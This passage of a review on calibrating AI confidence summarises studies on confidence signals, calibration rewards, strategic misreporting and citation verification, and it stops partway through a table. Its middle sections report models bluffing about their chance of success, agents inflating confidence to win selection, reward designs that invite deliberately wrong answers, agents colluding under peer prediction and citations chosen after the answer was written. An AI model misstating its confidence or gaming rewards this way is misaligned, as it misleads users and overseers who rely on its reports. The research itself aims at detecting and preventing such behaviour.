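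Models also use an internal confidence signal when they decide whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions. They recorded the probability it gave to each chosen option and rescaled these probabilities to match its accuracy. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to decline. The recorded confidence predicted which questions GPT-4o would decline, and its effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or topic. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77%.

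To test whether confidence causes this behavior, the researchers altered it directly in a larger, 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. They averaged the model's internal activity on questions where it was confident and subtracted the average for questions where it was not. While the model worked on new questions, they added this difference to push it toward high confidence or subtracted it to push it toward low confidence. The model declined 66.5% of the questions under the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push toward high confidence.

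The researchers separately asked the models to state their confidence. In all four models they analyzed, stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the rescaled token probabilities did. It still helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after they accounted for the token probabilities. In Gemma, each measure appeared to reflect part of the same internal activity.

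However, that activity doesn't reliably show whether an answer is right. Activity just before Gemma 27B answered separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59. Cacioli reached 0.84 with the smaller Gemma, but used open questions and took the reading at the end of the answer. The timing or the task could explain the difference, and the two experiments don't show which.

Using the signal to decline questions also improved accuracy only modestly. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Users also can't reliably set the confidence threshold through the prompt. When told to answer only if its confidence was above about 46%, GPT-4o declined half the questions on which it was 80% confident. Gemma hardly responded to that prompt until the researchers reworded it.

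### Why a right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing

Developers often train models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose an agent can't find the 1971 design report for the bridge, and its best guess at the design traffic has a 30% chance of being right. Guessing earns an average reward of 0.30, while answering "I could not find the figure" earns 0. The agent therefore does better to guess whenever the guess has any chance of being right. It also loses nothing by adding "95% sure", since the reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence.

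In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured how this reward affects Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. A third of the examples lacked both of the necessary paragraphs, and another third lacked one. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the AUROC of the stated confidence fell from 0.54 to 0.50.

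The reward had a mixed effect on calibration. On HotpotQA itself, the ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37, as one would expect if the model remained very confident but was right more often. On six other question sets, accuracy hardly changed and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

A penalty for wrong answers would discourage guessing. If a wrong answer lost 1 point, the guess about the bridge would score 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 on average, and the agent would do better to admit that it had found nothing. But the penalty only teaches the agent when to answer, not to state its confidence as 30%.

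### A reward for accuracy and honest confidence

Damani and colleagues add the Brier score to the reward and call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

A right answer at 80% earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and a wrong answer at 80% earns −0.64. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

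p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

As with the Brier score, the agent does best to report the probability it believes (q = p), which gives it an average score of p². This is larger for a likelier answer, so the agent also does best to give the answer it thinks most likely. If it believes that a design figure of 9,000 has a 60% chance of being right and 12,000 has a 30% chance, it expects to score 0.36 on average by reporting 9,000 with 60% confidence and 0.09 by reporting 12,000 with 30% confidence.

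The Brier score alone would not work as a reward, because an agent could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a false answer, such as a design traffic of minus four vehicles, at 0% confidence. The next table compares that choice with honest answers under three rewards. The last column replaces the squared error in RLCR with the logarithmic penalty.

| Chance p that the answer is right | Brier score alone | RLCR | Right answer plus log penalty |
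|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Under the Brier score alone, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores better than any uncertain answer. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that reward only calibration have this weakness. It remains when a correct answer also earns 1 point, if the penalty is logarithmic. An honest answer with probability p of being right then earns p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. At p = 0.5 the honest answer earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, and the agent does better to be wrong on purpose whenever p is below about 0.65.

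Giving more points for right answers would lower the 65% threshold but never remove the problem. As p approaches 0, the average logarithmic penalty shrinks more slowly than p, so sabotage still scores better when an answer is sufficiently unlikely to be right. The Brier penalty can never exceed 1, so one point for a right answer is enough to outweigh it. A scorer could also limit the logarithmic penalty by restricting confidence to between 1% and 99%, but a right answer would then have to earn about 4.6 points.

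RLCR weakens the incentive to improve a poor answer. Raising the chance of being right from 5% to 15% adds 0.10 to the average reward under the plain reward but only 0.02 under RLCR. When the chance is above 50%, RLCR gives the stronger incentive. Overall accuracy on HotpotQA was only slightly lower after training with RLCR (62.1%) than with the plain reward (63.0%).

### What the training achieved

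On HotpotQA, the ECE was 0.03 after RLCR and 0.37 after plain training. RLCR's AUROC was 0.69 and its Brier score was 0.21. Always stating the base rate of 62.1% would have given a Brier score of 0.235, so the trained model did slightly better than stating the base rate, which none of the coding estimates did. In a separate run on mathematics problems, the ECE was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the plain reward.

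Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from asking the model to think about its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues gave the plainly trained model the same prompt to analyze its doubts before stating a confidence, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without any such analysis.

The model trained on HotpotQA was much less well calibrated on other subjects. Its ECE on the six other sets of questions was 0.21, which was seven times its error on HotpotQA but still better than the original model's 0.40 and the 0.46 after plain training. The trained model could also give high confidence to contradictory answers. On unfamiliar subjects, its confidence in different answers to the same question often added up to more than 100%.

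*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-8B. After RLCR training on mathematics, the model's ECE was 0.14 on mathematics and 0.31 on general reasoning. Its confidence also did not fall enough on harder questions. Its accuracy was 39.1 points lower on one set of mathematics problems than on another, but its mean confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

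They trace this to the numbers a model already tends to write. Before training, the three models they examined gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model writes. If a model writes "95%" nearly every time and "40%" once in a thousand answers, training hardly strengthens the 40% answer, even if it is accurate and gets a much better reward, because it appears so rarely. The model mostly moves between a few high numbers until the average is about right.

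During one RLCR run, ECE fell while AUROC did not rise. On the final mathematics tests, however, AUROC was 0.82 for the trained model and 0.72 for the original, so RLCR seems to have improved discrimination somewhat.

Wang and colleagues' proposed remedy is to show the model a wide range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning begins. They sampled 50 answers to each training question and gave each answer a target confidence halfway between its own correctness (100% or 0%) and the share of the 50 that were right. If 40% were right, the target is 70% for a right answer and 20% for a wrong one, which still averages 40% across all 50. They trained the model on equal numbers of answers at every target level, then applied RLCR. The ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on general reasoning.

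A failed experiment by Cacioli supports including examples of low confidence in training. Cacioli first trained the small Gemma model only on questions it usually got right, so nearly all the confidence targets were 95%. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.55 to 0.51. When the training also included questions it usually got wrong, the AUROC rose to 0.77, but accuracy dropped by 7.5 points and the model learned to state almost no confidence levels except 5% and 95%. Cacioli had planned only the first version in advance, so the second result needs repeating.

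### Training an agent to predict the outcome of a whole task

RLCR scores a single answer, but an agent may take dozens of steps before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) asked an agent built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to state at every step the chance that the whole task would succeed. The agent attempted each task six times. At each step, a stated confidence c earned a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where Y was 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. Four versions of the method adjusted this reward, for example to keep the agent from always stating the same number. The agent still received a separate reward for completing the task.

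The main test was ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent carries out household chores. After training, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier score fell from 0.25 to between 0.044 and 0.054. The agent completed about a fifth of its tasks both before and after training.

Hathidara points out that much of this gain came from learning the base rate. Of all steps, 5.7% belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's mean confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that reported 5.7% confidence at every step would have an ECE near 0 and a Brier score of 0.054, as good as the worst of the four versions.

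The first three steps of each attempt give a better test, because the number of steps taken barely predicts the outcome that early. Of these early steps, 20.1% belonged to successful attempts, and an agent that always stated 20.1% as its confidence would score 0.161. The trained agents did slightly better, scoring between 0.137 and 0.157. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, between 56% and 66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49% before training.

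An agent can be well calibrated and have a high AUROC just by recognizing which tasks are easy, without knowing anything about how a particular attempt is going. Suppose it attempts two tasks ten times each, succeeding nine times on the first and once on the second. If it always states 90% confidence on the first task and 10% on the second, it is perfectly calibrated and its AUROC over all 20 attempts is 0.90. But within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because its confidence is the same whether it succeeds or fails.

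Hathidara therefore also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. In ALFWorld, training produced no detectable improvement in this comparison. The AUROC in the first three steps was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards. Only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training, so the comparison could have missed a small gain. The agent did learn to recognize earlier which tasks it would fail. With all tasks pooled, the AUROC at the first step rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70.

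The result was better in TextWorld, a set of text-adventure games, where training raised the AUROC for attempts at the same task by 0.27 at the first step and 0.07 over the first three steps. The gain disappeared over the whole attempt. A live test in WebShop, a simulated online store, was inconclusive because the agent succeeded too rarely. In these experiments, the trained confidence was more useful for deciding which tasks to give an agent than which of its attempts at a task to accept.

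## Agents that gain from misstating their confidence

The coding reviewers in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues reported 73% confidence in patches that worked 35% of the time. They had nothing obvious to gain from a high estimate, so they had probably misjudged the patches. An agent that benefits from reporting high confidence could produce the same record by estimating 35% internally and reporting 73%, and a reader who sees only reports and outcomes can't tell the two apart. Relabeling 73% as 35% corrects the first agent's reports as long as its errors follow the same pattern, but the second agent has a reason to report 90% as soon as readers start discounting 73%.

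For a language model, a gain is whatever its training rewards or it is prompted to maximize. Researchers can separate misreporting from misjudgment by telling the model its true chance of success, which leaves it nothing to misjudge, or by asking the same question with and without something at stake.

### Talk that costs nothing

Economists studied this kind of report before there were language models. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) describes an informed sender who can send any message without penalty and a receiver who acts on it, a situation now called cheap talk. According to the summary in *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), the messages carry less information as the two sides' interests diverge, and eventually carry none.

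A small example shows why. Suppose an agent's chance of success is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the agent wants the user to act as if it were higher by an amount b. She can't take exact numbers at face value, because an agent at 50% would simply add b. Two vague messages, "low" and "high", can still be believable if an agent exactly at the cutoff a between them doesn't care which one it sends. After "low" the user expects a chance of a/2, and after "high" she expects (1 + a)/2. The agent at the cutoff would like her to expect a + b, which must therefore lie halfway between the two:

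a + b = ½ [a/2 + (1 + a)/2], so a = ½ − 2b

If b is 0.1, the cutoff is 30%, and the user can learn at most whether the chance is above or below it. If b reaches 0.25, the cutoff falls to 0 and she learns nothing.

### The Confidence Game

Arghal and colleagues add a fee, a reputation and a second round. In each round, the agent privately sees its true chance of success, which is 85% on an easy task and 15% on a hard one. It then reports one of those two numbers. The user either pays the agent a fee to do the task or does it herself, which takes more effort but always works. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails. The user sees how well the agent did only if she delegates.

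Let success be worth r to her, her own effort cost e, and the fee be c. Doing the task herself earns r − e. Delegating a task with chance p of success earns rp − c on average. She should delegate when

rp − c > r − e, which means p > 1 − (e − c)/r

With a reward of 10, an effort of 6 and a fee of 2, the threshold is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. She earns 4 by working alone. If she delegates, on average she earns 6.5 on an easy task and loses 0.5 on a hard one.

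She doesn't know whether her agent is honest or how able it is. An honest agent always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one reports whatever earns the most fees. Whether honest or strategic, an able agent finds 80% of tasks easy and a less able one 20%. She updates her beliefs about honesty and ability together, and one event can move them in opposite directions. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the agent is honest and a 50% chance that it is able, and she expects strategic agents always to report 85%. If the agent reports 85% and succeeds, her belief that it is able rises to 75%, but her belief that it is honest falls to 46%, because honest agents make that report less often than strategic ones. If it reports 85% and fails, her belief that it is able falls to 36% and her belief that it is honest falls to 13%.

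### Why honest reporting unravels

Suppose the user believes that every report is honest. She then takes a report of 85% to mean that the task is easy, and since 15% of easy tasks fail anyway, she puts any failure down to bad luck. An agent with a hard task can therefore claim 85%, collect the fee and keep its reputation. Every strategic agent would do this, so her belief would be wrong. Honest reporting is thus not an equilibrium, a pattern of behavior in which neither side can do better by changing only its own part.

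A user who expects some agents to bluff has to discount honest agents' reports too. If half the agents are honest, half the tasks are easy and strategic agents always report 85% confidence, then a third of the 85% reports come from hard tasks. Agents succeed at 62% of the tasks for which they report 85%. Delegating one of these tasks gains the user 0.17 over working alone, compared with 2.5 if all agents were honest. If only 40% of agents are honest, the success rate drops to 59% and she stops delegating.

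Reputation restrains the agent somewhat. In this example, a failure costs it the next task. Bluffing on a hard task brings in the current fee plus a 15% chance of the next one, while an honest report gives up the current fee and secures the next. If the agent puts weight δ on the current round and 1 − δ on the next, bluffing pays when

δ + 0.15(1 − δ) > 1 − δ, which means δ > 0.46

A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time. It never stops completely, because the user would then go back to blaming failures on bad luck. An agent whose reputation can survive a failure bluffs on every hard task, however patient it is. Arghal and colleagues also find equilibria in which the agent understates its confidence on easy tasks, but only when the user thinks fewer than half of agents are honest.

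### Telling a language model its true chances

gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, played the agent in a test of how a real model behaves in this game. The prompt gave the payoffs, described the user as rational, and stated whether the model's chance of success on the current task was 85% or 15%. It also described the model as "STRATEGIC" and of high ability, stated that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth, and instructed the model to maximize its total payoff. Before choosing a report, the model had to write down its expected payoff from each possible report, in this round and the next.

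Across 4,000 trials, the model claimed 85% confidence on 56% of the tasks where it was told its chance of success was 15%. It understated its confidence on fewer than 2% of easy tasks. Misjudgment can't explain the difference, because the model was given the true figure.

The model would have gained by bluffing more often. It bluffed on 72% of hard tasks in the situations where the theory predicts a bluff on every one. One reason is that its estimate of the chance that the user would accept a confident report was about 68%, when she was certain to accept. The bluffing rate also depended heavily on the prompt. It was 56% with this prompt and between 62% and 86% with four other versions.

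In a second experiment, the model answered 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions without being told its chances. It answered each question twice, once plainly and once inside the game, and could report any confidence from 0 to 1.

| | Asked plainly | Inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Mean stated confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Accuracy | 73% | 67% |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 29 points | 14 points |
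| Accuracy of answers given 90% or more | 87% | 74% |

Overconfidence rose from 10 to 19 points, but only about a third of the increase came from higher stated confidence. The rest came from a drop in accuracy that the researchers could not explain. Stated confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which is better evidence that the incentive made the reports less informative.

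These experiments show that a model will misreport a probability it has been given when its instructions reward doing so and come close to permitting it. They are much weaker evidence about deployed agents. A coding agent's prompt doesn't normally mention a fee or call the agent strategic, so any motive to misreport would have to come from its training, for instance from rewards for answers that users accept. Arghal and colleagues suspect that tuning on human feedback can create such a motive, but they tested only one model, which was already a year old, and they wrote the motive into its prompt.

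### What the bluffing costs the user

The gains from delegation are what a user earns with an honest agent beyond what she would earn alone. Arghal and colleagues calculated that the measured bluffing would destroy 68% of these gains for a user who takes reports at face value. A sophisticated user, who knows how often the agent bluffs and what mix of agents she faces, would avoid only 29% of that loss. She could not avoid the other 71%, because a bluffing agent gives the same report for easy and hard tasks, so she cannot tell them apart.

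For example, suppose the user with a threshold of 0.6 has 100 tasks, half of them easy, and every agent is strategic and bluffs on 56% of hard tasks. She would earn 400 working alone and 525 with honest agents. With the bluffing agents, she delegates 78 tasks, 28 of them hard, and earns 399. If she knows the bluffing rate, she can calculate that tasks reported at 85% confidence succeed 59.9% of the time, just below her threshold. She then delegates nothing and earns 400, recovering only 1 of the 126 she lost to bluffing.

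The 68% comes from a formula, not from observing users. The formula assumes that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, which the experiment never measured. About two thirds of the loss falls in that round. Under the most manipulative prompt, the figure was 85%.

### Which assumptions a contract or an audit could change

The easiest assumption to change is that the agent gets paid whatever happens. Paying only for success is not enough, because an agent with a 15% chance of success still expects 0.15 × 2 = 0.30 from a bluff and nothing from an honest report. The contract also has to penalize failure. Any penalty above about 0.35 makes the bluff unprofitable, because the expected penalty (0.85 × 0.35) then outweighs the expected payment of 0.30. With a penalty of 0.35, an agent with an easy task still expects about 1.65. Bonds in disputes over claims work in a similar way. The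 penalty would fall on the company that provides the agent, so it would change the reports only if the company trains or instructs the model differently.

Two rounds are also very few. An agent that bluffs on 56% of its hard tasks succeeds on about 60% of the tasks for which it states 85% confidence, and after 25 such tasks the shortfall is 3.5 standard errors. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that the number of outcomes needed to detect an exaggeration grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting an exaggeration half as large takes four times as many outcomes.

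The short-sighted user in the game never delegates a task just to learn about the agent. Arghal and colleagues acknowledge that a user who experimented would learn more. An auditor could experiment for her by running the agent on a random sample of the tasks she chose not to delegate.

Allowing more than two confidence levels doesn't seem to help much. In the mathematics experiment, the model could choose any number, but 56% of its reports inside the game were exactly 100%.

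### Paying for accuracy when the agent wants the job

The user in the Confidence Game can't reward the agent for accuracy. If she could, a strictly proper score such as the Brier score would make honesty the agent's best policy, as long as the score was its only reward. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, examined experts who also have a stake in the decision their forecast informs. In his example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster about rain before choosing whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so an ordinary proper score leaves her a reason to overstate the chance of rain.

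Boutilier proposes a compensation rule in which the mayor subtracts what the forecaster gains from the decision and then pays a proper score, so the forecaster is left with only the score. In the Confidence Game, this would mean cancelling the fee and paying for accuracy instead. The mayor needs an accurate figure for the forecaster's private gain. If she has only a rough estimate, she can limit the exaggeration but can't generally rule it out.

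Lovén and Tarkoma consider a user who can't change the payments and can only choose which reports to approve. If approval is worth v to an agent, and the agent loses (q − p)² in expected Brier score by exaggerating from p to q, it will exaggerate by up to √v to get approved. When v is 0.09, that is 30 percentage points, so a user who wants to approve agents with a true chance above 60% should require a report of 90%. Agents with a true chance between 60% and 90% will all report 90%, while those below 60% would lose more by exaggerating that far than approval is worth. The user then approves the right agents, but a report of 90% may mean a true chance of 61%, which would mislead anyone else who reads it. The scheme fails if v is more than 0.16, because some agents below 60% then gain by reporting 100%.

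### When the report decides whether anyone sees the result

Both schemes score every report, including those on tasks the user chose not to delegate. In the Confidence Game, the user never learns how those tasks would have gone. If she scores only the delegated tasks, the scoring rule is no longer proper, so an agent can sometimes gain by misstating its confidence.

Suppose a client pays an agent 1 − (q − y)² for each task she delegates and nothing for the others, where q is the agent's reported chance of success and y is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent with a 15% chance earns nothing if it says so. If it says 60% and she delegates the task, it expects to earn 1 − (0.45² + 0.15 × 0.85) = 0.67, so it gains by overstating its confidence. Now suppose she charges (q − y)² for each delegated task and nothing for the others. An agent with an 85% chance expects to lose 0.13 if it reports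 honestly and gets the task, but loses nothing if it says 15% and is turned away, so it gains by understating its confidence and avoiding work it would probably do well. The two scores differ only by a constant, which would not affect the agent's incentives if she scored every task.

Lovén and Tarkoma credit Othman and Sandholm (2010) with showing that a scoring rule can stop being proper when decisions depend on the report, and Chen and colleagues (2014) with identifying the decision rules that keep it proper, which are random and give every available option some chance. The user could delegate 5% of low-confidence tasks anyway and multiply the score on them by 20, which gives the agent the same expected score as if she saw every outcome. But she expects to lose 4.5 on each hard task she delegates this way, compared with doing it herself.

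### Audited pivot scoring

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a platform where several agents each produce a candidate answer and the platform forwards the answers with the highest stated confidence. Paying agents by Brier score alone does not keep them honest near the cutoff. An agent that overstates its confidence by d loses ηd² in expected payment, where η is the weight on the score. If η is 1, overstating by two percentage points reduces the expected payment by 0.0004, so an agent within two points of the cutoff will exaggerate if being selected is worth more than that.

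Their rule, audited pivot scoring, pays each agent

−G − pivot charge + (1/ε) × [x·y + η(1 − (q − y)²)]

G is the agent's benefit from selection, which the first term cancels. The platform audits the candidate with probability ε, whether or not it selected the candidate, and pays the amount in brackets only if it audits. Dividing by ε keeps the average payment the same however rare audits are. The agent's position is worth x, or 0 if the platform did not select the candidate. The pivot charge is the value the other agents' reports would add without this agent, minus the value they add with it.

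Suppose a platform has one position worth 1, agent A believes its answer has a 50% chance of being right, and agent B reports 60%. Under audited pivot scoring, if A reports 50%, the platform selects B and A pays no charge. If A claims 61%, it takes the position from B and pays a charge of 0.60, but it expects only 0.50 from its answer. Its expected loss is 0.10, plus about 0.012 (0.11²) from the Brier score. Boutilier's compensation rule would charge only the 0.012. Honest reporting is best for A under both rules, but an exaggeration that changes the selection costs much more under audited pivot scoring.

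Zhou and colleagues had six agents built on Qwen and DeepSeek models compete for two places on each of 200 web-search queries. Rewarding the agents for being selected raised their stated confidence by 22 points, and 96% of those that could get over the selection cutoff by raising their confidence did so. Adding a reward based on the Brier score cut the rise to 7 points, but 52% still got over the cutoff this way.

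The models had more help in the test of the full mechanism. A tool showed each agent the expected payoff of every report it could make before the agent chose one.

| Payment rule, with the tool | Mean distance from the agent's own belief | Crossed the cutoff | Same selection as honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier payment only | 33 points | 75% | 0% |
| Boutilier's compensation rule | 0.7 points | 2.1% | 92.5% |
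| Audited pivot scoring | 1.4 points | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Boutilier's older rule produced reports closer to the agents' beliefs than audited pivot scoring did, and it matched the honest selection more often. But audited pivot scoring did better in simulations where the agents' payoff estimates were noisy, reducing wrong selections from 18.6% to 11.2%. It also did better when the platform misjudged the value of selection by 5%, matching the honest selection 47% of the time, compared with about 15% for the older rule.

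An agent that is shown the payoffs only has to pick the largest number. The experiment without the tool did not include either of the two better rules, so nobody yet knows whether models would respond to them unaided. Auditing only 10% of candidates also made the variance of the payments 15 to 30 times as high as with full auditing. Zhou and colleagues leave out benefits from outside the platform and collusion between agents, and a company with two agents on the same platform could have both.

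### Scoring agents against one another

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed peer prediction, which scores each of two agents on how well its report predicts the other's. Unlike an audit, this method doesn't need someone who can find out the truth.

Suppose the county council can't obtain the 1971 design report for its bridge. Agents A and B each study different surviving records and say whether the design figure was 9,000 vehicles a day. Before they look, yes and no are equally likely, and each agent's records point to the right answer 80% of the time. If A's records say yes, the chance that B's also say yes is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The scorer treats a "yes" from A as a 68% forecast that B will say yes, and a "no" as a 32% forecast, then uses the Brier score to compare that forecast with B's answer.

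If B is honest, A's expected penalty is 0.218 when it reports what it found and 0.347 when it reports the opposite. An agent that never looked at the records has an expected penalty of at least 0.25, which it gets by forecasting 50%. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) gives the general principle that when agents start from the same beliefs, a proper score favors the one with more information. So peer prediction can reward both honesty and effort without anyone learning the true figure.

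It can reward collusion even more. If both agents agree to always say yes, each gets a penalty of (1 − 0.68)² = 0.10, less than half the penalty for honest answers. *Trust via Reputation of Conviction* (Iyengar, 2026) states that judging a claim by agreement among sources works only if the sources can reasonably be expected not to collude.

Language models can also agree on an error without planning to. Two copies of one model may have learned the same wrong figure, and peer prediction would reward both for repeating it. The coding models that Kaddour and colleagues tested usually made the same prediction about a task, and it was usually wrong. Lovén and Tarkoma write that when all reporters exaggerate by the same amount, their reports look exactly like honest reports of a better situation.

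Scoring many claims together stops the simplest kind of collusion, in which agents always say yes. The scorer measures how often A and B match on the same claim, then subtracts how often A's answer on one claim matches B's on another. Agents that always say yes score 1 − 1 = 0, while honest agents in the bridge example score 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. But two agents could agree to say yes only when a claim contains an even number. If half the claims do, they score 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 without reading any records.

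## What a citation asserts and how it is checked

A citation gives the county council something it can check for itself, which agreement between agents does not. An agent that writes "Design report, 1971" beside the figure of 9,000 vehicles a day asserts that the report exists, that it covers this bridge and that it contains the figure. Most readers also assume that they could get the report, that it is a fair sample of the evidence, and that the agent took the figure from it. Any of these can be false, and some errors are much harder to detect than others. The table lists them from the easiest to detect to the hardest.

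| What goes wrong | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | Nobody wrote a design report in 1971 | Look up its title, authors and date |
| Nobody can reach it | The link leads to a deleted page | Open the link |
| It is about something else | The report describes another bridge | Compare its topic with the claim |
| It does not support the claim | The report covers this bridge but gives 6,000 vehicles | Compare the relevant passage with the claim |
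| It supports the claim only in part or out of context | The report gives 9,000 "on weekdays, once the bypass opens" | Read the surrounding text and check every qualifier |
| It is unreliable, or shares an origin with other sources | Three news articles repeat one mistaken press release | Assess the type of source and trace the figure to its origin |
| The agent added it afterwards | The agent remembered 9,000 from its training, then found a report to match | Alter the sources and see whether the citation moves |

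### From existence to support

A catalogue search that finds nothing doesn't prove a source was invented, because the catalogue may not hold it. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automatic check agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample, partly for this reason and partly because it couldn't judge whether a real work supported the claim. The researchers therefore used a language model with web search to recheck every citation the automatic check failed to confirm. They counted a real work cited with the wrong year as real, but a real title with another work's authors as fabricated, because no work fits that description.

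A source may exist but be inaccessible. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried to download 396,670 web pages cited by ten models and succeeded with 58.3%. Many of the pages they couldn't download were on forums that block automated visitors. Seo and colleagues argue that these forums are often poor sources, so the true rates of citation failure must be higher than the rates they measured. This is plausible for failures of source quality, but it is less clear that models misreport forums more often than they misreport other pages.

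A source on the right topic may contradict the claim. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, give the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, citing a calculus textbook. The citation passes a test of topic because the textbook covers Taylor series, but the textbook defines them as infinite sums. A correct answer can also come with an irrelevant citation. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) describes an agent that correctly judged a claim about nerve cell death to be supported, but cited a sentence about sensing the size of microbes.

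Seo and colleagues use a five-level scale of support because a claim can resemble its source while dropping a qualifier or reversing the direction of an effect. A source may also be out of date, such as an inspection schedule that the state has since replaced. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether language models can detect outdated sources. With a complete record of replaced documents, the models did nearly as well as a simple lookup. When some entries were missing from the record, they identified markedly fewer outdated citations than they had from the texts alone.

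Seo and colleagues rate the reliability of each type of publication for each subject. A personal blog may be good enough for a cooking question but not for a medical one. This is easy to automate, but because it rates only the type of source, an official report with a misprint still gets the top rating. Checking citations one at a time also can't reveal that sources share an origin, because each of the three news articles in the table does support the claim.

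### Citations added after the answer

An agent can write an answer it already knows and then look for a source that fits. Such a citation may pass every other test without showing where the claim came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) therefore calls a citation faithful only if the answer causally depends on the cited document.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, test for this by having a model answer a question from five passages and cite one passage for each sentence. They then copy four words of the answer into a passage the model didn't cite, and ask again. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. When they added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary. Depending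 on the set of questions, 3% to 15% of the original model's citations moved this way.

The test needs a control, because the model might have cited the passage even if it had not been altered. When Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages that the answer already cited for another sentence, 79% to 90% of the new answers cited those passages. Without the planted words the figure was 100%, so planting them did not raise the citation rate.

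The test can expose a citation added after the answer, because if the citation moves, the model evidently chose it by matching words. The test can't rule out such a citation when it stays, because the model may still have known the answer before it read anything.

### Counting citations and counting claims

Two shares summarize how well a report's citations hold up:

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

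coverage = claims that their citations support / all claims

Researchers often call coverage "citation recall". Here are three ways an agent might cite sources for the same ten claims:

| What the agent cites | Citations | Citations that support their claim | Claims with support | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source for every claim | 10 | 7 | 7 | 70% | 70% |
| One source for each of the five claims it is surest of | 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 50% |
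| Three sources for every claim | 30 | 9 | 9 | 30% | 90% |

The agent raises its precision from 70% to 100% by citing less, but its claims are the same and the reader has lost two good citations. Citing more raises coverage. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) gives the extreme example of a response citing every page on the internet for every statement. That response would have high coverage but low precision, so a scorer needs to measure both.

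The definition of precision also affects whether an agent should offer corroboration. Suppose the agent cites three documents for the figure of 9,000 vehicles: the design report, a memo that gives 4,500 per lane, and a drawing that shows two lanes. The design report supports the claim alone, while the memo and drawing support it only together. The formula in *Wyvern* (2026), which follows *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), counts a citation only if it supports the claim alone or if the others would fail to support it without that citation. The memo and drawing meet neither condition, so precision is one in three. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) proposes also counting a citation that completes the support given by others, which makes precision three in three. An agent trained on the first formula would learn to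 leave out the memo and the drawing.

### How the checker's choices change the result

An automatic checker splits the report into claims, decides which citations belong to each claim, fetches the sources and judges whether they support the claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary program for the first two steps and a language model to judge support. In this system, a citation at the end of a passage covers all the uncited sentences before it, because models often cite one source for several related sentences. A claim fails if the source contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves it uncertain.

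Suppose a paragraph has five sentences and one citation at the end. The source supports sentences 2, 4 and 5, contradicts sentence 1 and doesn't address the claim in sentence 3.

| Checker's rule | Sentences that pass |
|---|---|
| The citation covers only the last sentence | 1 of 1 (100%) |
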